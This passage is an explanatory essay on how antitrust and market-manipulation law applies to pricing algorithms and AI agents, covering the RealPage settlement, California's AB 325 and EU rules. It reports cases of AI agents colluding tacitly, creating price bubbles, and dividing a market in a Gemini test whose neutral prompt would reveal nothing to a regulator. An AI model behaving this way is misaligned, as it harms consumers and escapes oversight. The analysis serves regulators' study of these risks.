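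The best-known case about pricing software is against RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. The settlement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) bars RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), the restriction covers rivals' nonpublic data while the software runs and data from active leases while it is trained. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026.

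Fortune (2025) reports that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under the settlement. The settlement changes what the company may do, but adds little to the penalty in the deterrence condition. It also doesn't establish that RealPage broke the law.

Landlords have settled too. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines competitively sensitive information as data about particular properties that someone could reasonably use to work out rental supply, demand or prices. Advertised rents remain available. A later U.S. Department of Justice document treats as public the asking prices a landlord gives to anyone who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter.

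This limits what the settlement can prevent. The fragility study presents its result on unequal data as support for the government's approach. But in that experiment, one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, whereas RealPage's software can still use public rents. Most of the agents that charged high prices in the pricing experiments had no information more private than a rival's past prices.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", whether or not it uses private data. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, explains that this means an algorithm that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into following its recommendations. According to the California Legislature's *AB 325* analysis,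 a plaintiff only needs to make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out independent action. This makes it easier to start a case, but the plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy or coercion to win.

New York's law is narrower. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith describe it in *AB 325 and SB 763* as a law about pricing recommendations for residential property, so it wouldn't cover agents that sell drinks or trade securities.

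Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't avoid liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm. That rule doesn't settle whether independent algorithms that keep prices high have broken the law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) sees a credible argument that existing rules don't cover agents that learn to collude without communicating. It quotes Britain's competition authority as saying in 2021 that its power to act in such cases was "as yet unclear".

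### Who told the agents to care about rivals?

Suppose owner A alone tells its agent to value B's profit as much as A's own. A has no agreement with B, so the ban on agreements probably doesn't apply. California's law doesn't either if only A uses the software. Yet in the duopoly this choice alone raises the price to 55. B ends up with all the sales, so A's losses are likely to deter A more than the law does.

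If A and B both give this instruction independently, they still have no agreement, but American courts can infer one from parallel conduct that would make little sense for each firm acting alone. In the duopoly, an agent that cares about the rival costs its owner money if the other agent stays selfish, so a court could infer an agreement if both owners gave the instruction. But in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, giving the rival moderate weight can make an owner money even if the other agent stays selfish, so each owner has an innocent explanation.

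Telling a rival about the instruction would be riskier. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that in Europe, a company that receives sensitive information from a competitor may need to distance itself publicly to avoid liability. The law firm thinks authorities could apply similar reasoning when agents message each other, and hold owners responsible for failing to install safeguards.

Authorities have stronger grounds for a case if one vendor writes the same concern for rivals into both owners' agents. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, travel agencies used a booking system that capped the discounts they could offer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and hadn't publicly distanced themselves from it. Owners who knew how the vendor's agents worked would be in a similar position, while owners who didn't know would have a better defence.

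In California, both the vendor and the owners could fall under AB 325 if the agents use competitors' data and a plaintiff can prove a conspiracy or coercion. The outcome is harder to predict elsewhere in the United States because courts have disagreed about shared pricing software. The data rules in the RealPage settlement would not stop such a vendor, because agents that value both owners' profits can keep prices high using only public information.

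### Does manipulation law fill the gap?

Manipulation law can apply to a trader acting alone, but it often requires intent. The American ban on spoofing, for example, covers orders that a trader places with the intent to cancel them. An instruction to value rivals' profits shows that an owner wanted those rivals to do well, but not that it wanted to mislead anyone. For the same reason, the informed traders that held back their orders would be hard to prosecute, whether one owner, two owners or a vendor chose their goal.

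Creating a bubble and selling to momentum traders is closer to ordinary manipulation. The agents' owners could still say that they asked only for profit and never imagined a bubble. That defence is weaker in the European Union, where the Market Abuse Regulation also covers trades likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level. An authority there can rely more on the effects of the trades and less on the owner's intent.

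### Should regulators read the prompts?

Owners of language-model agents at least put their instructions in writing. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) propose that firms disclose their pricing prompts and test several wordings before using them. They also ask regulators to clarify when similar prompts could make firms liable.

Their own small test shows why reading prompts might not be enough to detect collusion. Two agents running on Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. With a prompt about beating the competitor, they had partly divided the market by the fifth round. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, they divided it completely after two rounds. Each prompt was run only once, for ten rounds, so the test can't establish that efficiency language causes this, but a regulator would have found nothing suspicious in the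 neutral prompt.

Disclosing agents' instructions would be more useful against agents that maximise joint profit, because an instruction to maximise "the combined profit of both owners" would expose them even if their behaviour did not.
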